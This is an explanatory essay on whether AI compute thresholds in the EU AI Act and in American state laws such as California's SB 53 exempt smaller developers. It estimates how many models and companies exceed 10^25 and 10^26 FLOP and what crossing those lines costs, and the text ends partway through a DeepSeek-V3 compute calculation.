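# Do compute thresholds exempt smaller AI developers? Counting models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

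## How a compute threshold decides who is regulated

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, that determines which AI developers have the strictest duties. A developer that uses more than this amount to train a model must, for example, assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents. Developers below the threshold are mostly exempt from these duties. The European Union and several American states use such thresholds.

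Lawmakers like compute thresholds partly because computation on this scale is expensive, so a high enough threshold should cover a few rich companies and exempt everyone else. California's legislators stated that aim in their findings, which call for tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an archive copy of the enacted law). The frontier here means the most capable models at a given time. Whether a threshold achieves this aim depends on how many models exceed it and what they cost. It also depends on definitions, because the laws differ on what counts as training, whose training counts, and whether company size matters.

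### What the threshold measures

Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numerical values inside it, in response to data. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. It is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 in a week would take about 53,000 A100s running at full speed, and more in practice, because real training runs fall well short of full speed.

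For language models there is a shortcut, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend as one acceptable method:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in which a model reads text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

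6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those active parameters are counted, so a model with a trillion parameters can take less compute to train than Llama did.

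A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%. It counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to lower-precision arithmetic does not help a model stay under the threshold.

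### The EU line ignores company size

The EU's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold for heavier duties of any law in force that publishes one. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The model's provider (the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market) must then evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to meet these duties, according to its *General FAQ*. The Commission uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide which models count as general-purpose. Those models carry lighter duties, mainly on documentation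 and copyright.

Article 51 has no revenue or headcount test, so a start-up with no income and a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has the same obligations as Google. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Because companies reserve chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run starts. With the notification, the provider may submit arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

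Winning that argument looks hard. The provider carries the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way. Safeguards do not help its case, because the European Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still has the risk and that putting them in place is part of the provider's job. The duties also apply while the Commission deliberates. Companies behind the leaders have a better chance, because "high impact" means matching or exceeding the most advanced models, which the Commission treats as a moving standard. The Commission also takes into account how far a model exceeds the threshold. A company that trains at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP while the leaders train at many times that ought to have a respectable case, and a better one each year. It still has to present that case to the Commission, and must do so again if the facts change substantially.

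The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The criteria include the model's number of users.

### The American laws add a revenue test

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Anyone who trains a model above that threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer".

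The lighter tier requires fairly little. A frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and contact details. A page in the technical document that most developers already publish is enough. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

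Large frontier developers have all of those duties, plus others that cost more to meet. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally.

Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million late in the process, as one of several changes meant to answer opponents, according to a September 2025 bill analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In the same round, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The $500 million figure therefore reflects bargaining at least as much as any estimate of what a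 company can afford, and raising it exempted developers with revenue between the two figures from the heavier duties.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025. Its final text adopts California's combined threshold of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS. An earlier draft used the cost of training instead. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two as a law about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires developers to have third parties evaluate their models, a requirement that legislators in California and New York considered and removed.

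These laws have two separate exemptions, one based on a model's training compute and the other on the company's revenue. People who say that the laws exempt small companies conflate the two. A retailer with $50 billion in sales can train a model with 10^24 FLOP and have no obligations under SB 53. Revenue matters only if a model exceeds the compute threshold. A start-up with $50 million in sales and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP must give California the short report and incident notices, and must meet all of the EU's requirements.

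Revenue is also an odd way to measure a developer's resources. In California, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors counts as small if it has nothing yet to sell. Because the state includes affiliates' revenue in the total, a tiny laboratory that a large company controls does not count as small.

### Who inherits the compute of a fine-tuned model

Few companies train a model from scratch, and many more fine-tune an open-weight model, which means they download parameters that are available to anyone and train them a little further on their own data. If the original developer's compute counts toward the fine-tuned model's total, a company that has spent a few thousand dollars could exceed the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

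Under SB 53, a company may become a frontier developer by fine-tuning another company's model. The compute total must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, published on the legal site Lawfare three weeks before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, Justin Curl (2025) took this to mean that the base model's compute probably counts. His example is Airbnb, which makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tunes Qwen for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, and its revenue would put it in the heavier tier. Airbnb could not easily check whether it had crossed the threshold, because Alibaba had not disclosed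 how much compute it used to train Qwen. A smaller developer that did the same would be in the lighter tier.

Airbnb would have a decent defence, though. The statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and here Alibaba used nearly all of that power. But the same clause refers back to the cumulative definition, so the wording supports either reading. Curl also points out that under the narrow reading, companies such as Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, could build on open-weight models near the frontier with little oversight. As a compromise, he proposes counting compute cumulatively but keeping the frontier developer label for companies with a substantial business in developing AI. The California Department of Technology, which must review the definitions every year,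 can recommend such a change, but only the legislature can make it.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the cutoff is instead a third of 10^25. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than either cutoff. Heim and Koessler put it at around 1% of the original training compute, with 14% the largest case they knew of among large models. Those numbers date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, but the European Commission expected few modifications to qualify when it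 wrote the rule. A company whose modification of a systemic-risk model exceeds the cutoff takes on the full set of duties for the new version.

Distillation, where a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", is harder to cover with a compute threshold. The Commission doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. Curl worries that under SB 53, too, a company could train a large teacher and release only a capable student that falls below the threshold. The company would still be a frontier developer if the teacher's training exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but the student would need no transparency report. A rival that distilled another company's model might have no obligations under the law.

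### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest argument for using such a blunt number, based on six properties of compute. The most important is that compute loosely tracks risk. Researchers have found that as training compute rises, a model's loss (its average error on the data) falls fairly predictably, a pattern known as a scaling law. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Criminals can do more with a more capable model, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures matter more. The link between compute and risk is also the most contested of the six properties, and the computer scientist Sara Hooker disputes it at length.

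Four of the others are practical. Compute is cheap to calculate. A developer can calculate it before training begins, so a regulator can ask for good security while the model is still in the making and already worth stealing. Cloud companies can confirm the figure without seeing anyone's code or data. And it is hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the line, with the same algorithms, gets a worse model. Compare a test of abilities, where a developer could train a model to do badly on the test and keep the ability. (Distillation weakens this point, as the student gets much of its ability from compute that may not count.)

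The sixth property is supposed to protect small companies. Compute costs money, so a compute threshold is roughly a spending threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. These estimates count only the chips for the final run and assume a rental price that Heim and Koessler called optimistic. They argued that start-ups and academics would stay below a threshold set at a suitable level.

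They want to use compute only as an initial filter because it is a "very crude proxy" for what regulators care about. Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. In their comparison of eleven possible measures, compute scores "medium" for its correlation with risk, below direct estimates of risk and tests of a model's abilities. They still choose it as the initial filter because the better measures can't be obtained cheaply and early. They conclude, in what seems the right principle, that cruder measures should trigger milder duties. A company whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards it needs. Crossing the threshold can also trigger precautions, provided the company may drop them if they prove unnecessary.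 They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a platform with 45 million monthly users must assess its systemic risks.

They judged the AI Act mostly sound by that standard, since developers of harmless models can contest the presumption. They were writing before the Commission published its guidelines, and this right has turned out to be narrower than their account suggests, because developers carry the burden of proof. I would not say SB 53 meets the standard perfectly, but it comes closer, since even its heavier tier mostly requires developers to write down and disclose how they handle risk.

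Both legislatures went against Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training, the first and largest training run, and leave out fine-tuning and everything else that follows. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training and that the later stages added little to total compute when they wrote. Recounting compute for every fine-tuned version would also bring far more companies under regulation. Under their rule, Airbnb's position would be simple because it did not pre-train Qwen. But the count would ignore improvements made after pre-training, which by the estimates they cite can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute.

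Heim and Koessler also concede that some models above the threshold will be harmless and some below it will be dangerous. Scaling laws describe past trends, and a new way of building AI could break them. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let more companies reach that ability, so a lower threshold would cover more of them. Falling chip prices don't change the risk of a 10^25 FLOP model, but they make it affordable to smaller companies, so a fixed threshold gradually covers the developers it was meant to exempt. Regulators could raise the threshold to exempt those companies again, but Heim and Koessler say this would mean accepting more risk.

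## How many models and developers are above each line

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes the most detailed public count of models above the EU's threshold. It lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that it believes took less but can't rule out. The newest entries are from mid-2025, and Epoch had added no more by late November 2026, so the list is about eighteen months out of date.

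The total had risen quickly until then. Using Epoch's data, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, put the total at zero in 2022, four in 2023, 24 at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025.

Far fewer models had reached the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch marks the Opus figure as speculative and thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below the threshold.

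### Twelve developers made the 33 models

Epoch lists models, but the laws put duties on companies. Sorting the models by developer gives this:

| Developer | Models above 10^25 | Largest estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) |
| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth) |
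| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) |
| Mistral | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) |
| Inflection | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2 and 2.5) |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models. Meta, Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco are among the largest companies in the world, and nobody designed a threshold to exempt them.

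Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu each crossed 10^25 FLOP with revenue far below California's $500 million line. Mistral, a Paris start-up, released Mistral Large in February 2024, ten months after its founding. Inflection, in California, had about 70 employees when it trained its two models, and Microsoft hired most of them in March 2024. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, had revenue of about 312 million yuan ($43 million) in 2024. But Inflection had raised more than $1 billion from investors, and Mistral had raised several hundred million euros. Anthropic and xAI were also below the revenue line when they first crossed 10^25.

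A quarter of the developers on the list were small companies by any ordinary measure of sales or staff, so the premise that only very large companies cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold was already false in early 2024. The premise held better at 10^26 FLOP, at least if xAI, which trained Grok-3 on a cluster worth an estimated $4 billion, counts as a very large company.

The smaller developers are also close to the threshold. The six lowest estimates on the list, all between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, belong to Inflection (both models), Mistral, Zhipu, Huawei and Aramco. Inflection may not have crossed the threshold. The company reported 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and the EU's presumption applies only to models trained with more than that. Inflection said Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch's estimate of GPT-4. Epoch raised the figure to 10^25 because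 Inflection-2.5 beats Inflection-2 on a range of tests.

### Where the estimates come from

Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch estimates most of the figures. When a company discloses a model's parameter count and the size of its training data, Epoch uses the approximation that the European Commission recommends. The estimates for GLM-4, Doubao-pro, Nemotron-4, Pangu Ultra and the two Llama models were made this way and are among the most reliable on the list.

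Epoch estimated the compute for GPT-4 and Grok-2 from the chips used and the length of the training run, relying partly on Musk's public statements for Grok-2. It sometimes estimates compute from cost instead. For Mistral Large, it used the known cost of training and the rental price of chips at Scaleway, a French cloud company. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch could infer only that its compute was between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The 3.4 × 10^25 on the list is roughly the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

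Many closed models come with no such clues, so Epoch estimates their training compute from their scores on standard tests, or benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with training compute, using models whose compute is known. It reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score, and takes the median across the available benchmarks. Because algorithms improve, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so score higher than their training compute would suggest.

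Epoch tested this method by hiding a model's true compute and estimating it from the other models' scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Near a threshold, that is enough to put a model on the wrong side. Alibaba trained Qwen-2.5 72B with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold, but the method put it above, at 1.5 × 10^25. When Epoch hid the whole Llama 3 family, the method estimated 2.0 × 10^25 for the 70-billion-parameter version, whose true figure is 6.3 × 10^24. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro are on the list at 1.6 × 10^25, estimated from their benchmark scores. If either estimate is 2.2 times too high, the true figure is about 7 × 10^24 and that model should not be on the list.

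Both errors that put a model on the wrong side of the threshold were overestimates, and I expect more overestimates than underestimates as time passes. A company with better algorithms gets higher scores from the same compute, so its model appears to have used more compute than it did. Epoch gave this as its reason for not estimating Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute from benchmarks. The bias matters especially for small companies, because an efficient newcomer with a strong model is the sort of developer this method would wrongly place above the line.

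Eight models on the list have no compute estimate. Epoch included them because they perform well and because their developers, OpenAI and Google, own enough chips to train a model above 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's video generator Sora is on the list because it outperforms Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train. Dropping all eight would leave 25 models and the same twelve developers.

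Epoch similarly grades the compute figures in its wider database, according to Epoch AI's *AI Models* page. "Confident" figures should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within 10 and "speculative" ones to within 30. Even the "confident" range is far wider than the 30% error that the European Commission allows developers. Outsiders can count roughly how many models are in scope, but only the developer can determine whether a model near the threshold is above it.

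### What the list leaves out

Epoch generally doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately, so the many variants of Llama 3.1 405B are one entry. However, o1 and o3 have their own entries even though OpenAI probably built them on an existing model. Leaving out variants makes little difference under the EU's one-third rule, but it could matter a great deal in California if officials adopt the broad reading of SB 53.

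The counts also omit unreleased models. This affects the American count more than the European one, because SB 53 covers developers from the start of training, whether or not they release the model. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, criticises this gap at length.

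Epoch's count may also miss some models. Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough hardware for large-scale training: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It searched for other developers' models mainly through leaderboards and download counts, so it could easily have missed a large model from a small company if the model was mediocre or built for a specialised use. The problem is worse at lower levels of compute. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable, meaning that they met its criteria for its main dataset, such as state-of-the-art results, many citations or wide use.

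Some of the 33 models are outside the EU's rules. Kumar and Manning point out that the AI Act doesn't cover models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and that video generators may not count as general-purpose. Models on the EU market before August 2025, including nearly everything on Epoch's list, have until August 2027 to comply.

### No official count

The European Commission should be able to replace these estimates. The AI Act requires it to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. No such list appears to be public yet, though the Commission should have the information, because providers have had to notify it of such models since August 2025. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that most of the relevant providers have signed its Code of Practice, a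 voluntary guide to meeting the duties, but doesn't say how many have. The closest thing to an official figure is in a 2025 set of questions and answers, where the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" develop these models.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 虎嗅网 puts the number of recipients at more than 30. These are providers of general-purpose models, a much wider category than developers above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission hasn't published their names, so the figure can't be used as a count of companies above that line.

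Epoch's main database is more current than its list of 33. It holds over 3,700 models, and the downloadable file is updated daily, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). Epoch hasn't used it to publish a new count of models above either threshold. It does name the largest publicly known training run, which as of September 2026 was still that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch estimates that run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 isn't on the list of 33, so the list is incomplete even for the largest models.

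### Forecasts of the number of models

Two groups published forecasts within weeks of each other in spring 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first estimates the compute of the largest training run in each future year by multiplying the money invested in the cluster, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, and the length of the run. Epoch then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below the largest roughly as it has been since 2010, with a few models close behind and many far smaller. It projects how many notable models will appear each year, draws that many from the distribution, and counts those above the threshold.

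Epoch's median scenario assumes that existing trends continue. Compute for the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the biggest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and eleven models a year are within a factor of ten of the largest. Epoch first assumed $300 billion but lowered the figure because the electricity demand looked unrealistic. In the conservative scenario, investment in a single cluster levels off at $30 billion, and only one or two developers keep spending at that level. In the aggressive scenario, a single cluster costs $1 trillion, and more than 50 models a year come close to the largest.

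Kumar and Manning start by projecting the world's total compute for AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They divide this among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. They assume the largest single run uses between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. They repeat the projection 1,000 times with varying assumptions to get a range of estimates.

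The table gives median forecasts of the cumulative number of models. The ranges show scenarios for Epoch's forecasts and 90% intervals for Kumar and Manning's.

| By the start of | Above 10^26: Epoch AI | Above 10^26: Kumar and Manning | Above 10^25: Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 7 (3–11) | 45 (32–64) |
| 2027 | 30 (10–80) | 24 (12–38) | 77 (51–119) |
| 2028 | 80 | 47 (27–81) | 117 (76–201) |
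| 2029 | | 81 (45–148) | 165 (103–306) |
| 2030 | 235 (61–528) | | |

The forecasts are close for 2027 but diverge afterwards, with Epoch's reaching 80 models a year earlier. Both extrapolate from Epoch's dataset of notable models and would share any gaps in it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasts based on separate data. Both groups tested their methods on past data. Epoch's predictions of the number of new models in a year were off by an average of five when made two years ahead and 8.5 when made five years ahead. Kumar and Manning's intervals contained every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but the intervals were wide.

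Kumar and Manning also estimated the effect of a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If a law covered only models within a factor of ten of that run, it would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend and a 90% range of 6 to 35. On Epoch's list, where Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would cover models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but none from the other seven developers on the list.

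### How the forecasts have held up

The forecast for 10^25 FLOP looks sound so far. Kumar and Manning expected 32 to 64 models above that line by the end of 2025, and Epoch had already found 33 by the middle of that year. In an April 2026 article for the regulatory news service MLex, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the coming months.

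Public estimates put only Grok-3, Grok 4 and possibly Claude Opus 4 above 10^26 FLOP. Both groups predicted far more, with forecasts of 7 to 10 models by the start of 2026 and 24 to 30 by the start of 2027. Estimates differ even for small counts. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate of two models above 10^26 in April 2025, but Grok-3 is the only model released by then with a figure that high on Epoch's list. The largest known training run has also grown more slowly than 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, it would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP a year later, four times the compute of Grok 4.

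Secrecy must explain part of the gap, because no one can confidently count a model whose developer discloses nothing. A commenter in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* guessed that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, took 10 to 25 times as much compute as GPT-4, which would put them between about 2 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Such guesses deserve some suspicion now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models fall below 10^26.

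The rest of the gap is probably real. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies use much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long, costly run. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. If companies can get the same improvement more cheaply, they have less reason to cross 10^26, and neither forecast allowed for that. Epoch said it left algorithmic progress out of its model because there was little evidence on how such progress affects investment.

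### Models are easier to forecast than companies

None of these projections gives the number of developers. Two hundred models above 10^26 FLOP could come from ten companies that each release a new model every few months, or from a hundred companies that each release one or two. The regulator would have a similar amount of paperwork to read in both cases, but smaller developers are more likely to be covered in the second. Epoch's list already shows the first pattern, with three companies responsible for more than half the models.

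Kumar and Manning come closest to addressing this, through their assumption about how much of a year's training compute the largest run uses. If it uses half, at most two developers can work at that scale, and if it uses 5%, at most twenty can. They expected the field to widen and pointed to xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers. But Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft a year before they published, and a few names are weak evidence of a trend. Epoch lists forecasting the number of developers among its priorities for future work.

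## What it costs to cross the line, and how that changes over time

Renting the chips for a training run costs roughly $20 million at 10^25 FLOP and roughly $200 million at 10^26 FLOP. A well-funded start-up can afford the smaller run but would struggle to pay for the larger one. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford both, but they will have less need to, because better algorithms let developers build capable models without reaching either threshold.

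### The price of the final run

The final run is the one that produces the released model. Its price depends on how fast a chip works and what it costs to rent:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, meaning the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed in practice, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million. Both costs are twice what Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024.

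Many developers achieve less than 40% utilisation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15% to 35% utilisation and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for an H800. This chip is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million, with a middle value of about $26 million.

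Published chip-hours from real training runs give figures between these estimates. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million hours on H200 chips for Apertus-70B, a public Swiss model with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens. Those parameter and token counts imply about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so at the same pace 10^25 would have taken 9.5 million hours, or $19 million at $2 an hour. The Chinese company DeepSeek got slightly more computation per chip-hour from its H800s when training DeepSeek-V3, and at that pace 10^25 would cost $16 million. So $20 million is a reasonable estimate, though a particular developer could pay half or twice as much.

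Newer chips do more work per hour but also cost more to rent. SK Telecom planned to train its model A.X K2 on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). With 33 billion active parameters and 8.2 trillion tokens, the model needed about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the run went to plan, each B200 did about one and a half times as much work per hour as DeepSeek's H800s. At that rate, renting a B200 at $3 an hour would cost about the same per FLOP as renting an H800 at $2.

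Lower-precision arithmetic makes it cheaper to reach the threshold. Denain and Wu put the H800's peak speed about 50% higher in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit, and the European Commission counts operations the same way at either precision. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training at the same utilisation therefore spends about a third less to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### What the price leaves out

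Before the final run, a developer pays for small-scale experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final runs with their total spending on R&D compute. Final runs accounted for about 10% of the total at OpenAI in 2024. The other two companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million in a year, 23% of it on final runs, and Z.ai had spent $216 million, 12% of it on final runs.

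At those ratios, a company that spends $20 million a year on final runs spends about $90 million to $210 million a year on total research computing, not including salaries and data costs.

The ratios are averages over all of a company's models, so they are a poor guide to the cost of any single model. A company that follows the leaders may also be able to skip much of the experimenting, since it can read their papers, train on their models' output, or know that something is possible. Denain and Wu found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai. The MiniMax result is uncertain because it depends on a rough estimate for the company's video models. Without those models, the company's share falls to about 12%.

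Smaller developers can raise this much money. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, reportedly closed a $500 million funding round in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and had roughly 300 employees in mid-2026 (The Decoder). A training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 4% of that round, and one of 10^26 FLOP about 40%, excluding experiments.

Z.ai spent about five times its 2024 revenue on research computing in the year to mid-2025, but reaching 10^26 FLOP would have taken that entire budget in a single run. It spent about $27 million on final training runs, spread over several models. On their 2025 budgets, companies of this size could afford to cross the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but not the American threshold of 10^26.

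### Cheaper chips bring more developers over the line

Epoch estimates that hardware price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a fixed amount of compute halves in about 2.6 years. A training run of 10^25 FLOP that costs $20 million now would cost $10 million in mid-2029, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost nine years to fall to $20 million.

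Rental prices give little sign that costs are falling any faster. DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour for an H800 in December 2024, and the midpoint of the range Denain and Wu used in March 2026 is about the same. Both figures are assumptions rather than prices actually paid, and they describe an ageing chip, but a small company renting H800s would have saved little by waiting those fifteen months.

Bigger budgets have contributed more than cheaper chips to the growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, investment in the hardware for the largest run has grown about threefold a year, while the compute used has grown 4.6-fold. Better hardware and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. If Z.ai's spending on final runs also tripled every year, it would go from $27 million to about $240 million in two years, enough for one run of 10^26 FLOP. Smaller developers' budgets may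 not keep pace with the leaders', but how soon they cross the American threshold will depend more on their investors than on chip prices.

### Better algorithms let capable models stay below it

As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. Epoch cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so matching it with less than 10^25 requires algorithms about 2.1 times as efficient. That improvement takes about 5 months at the fast end of the range and about 15 months at the slow end. At the same rates, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in 1.4 to 4 years.

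The newest figure comes from Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a year after Kimi K2. *Kimi K3*, arxiviq's summary of the company's technical report, puts the gain in scaling efficiency between the two models at 2.5-fold, which is within Epoch's range. At that rate, the compute needed to train a GPT-4-level model would fall below the EU's threshold in about ten months.

Cheaper chips widen the coverage of a fixed threshold, as Heim and Koessler pointed out, while better algorithms let capable models fall below it. People often run the two trends together as "AI is getting cheaper", and both do reduce the price of a given capability. Cheaper chips cut that price 1.3-fold a year and better algorithms cut it 2.5-fold, so together they cut it more than threefold.

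### DeepSeek-V3 and the models after it

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of a strong model well below both thresholds. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

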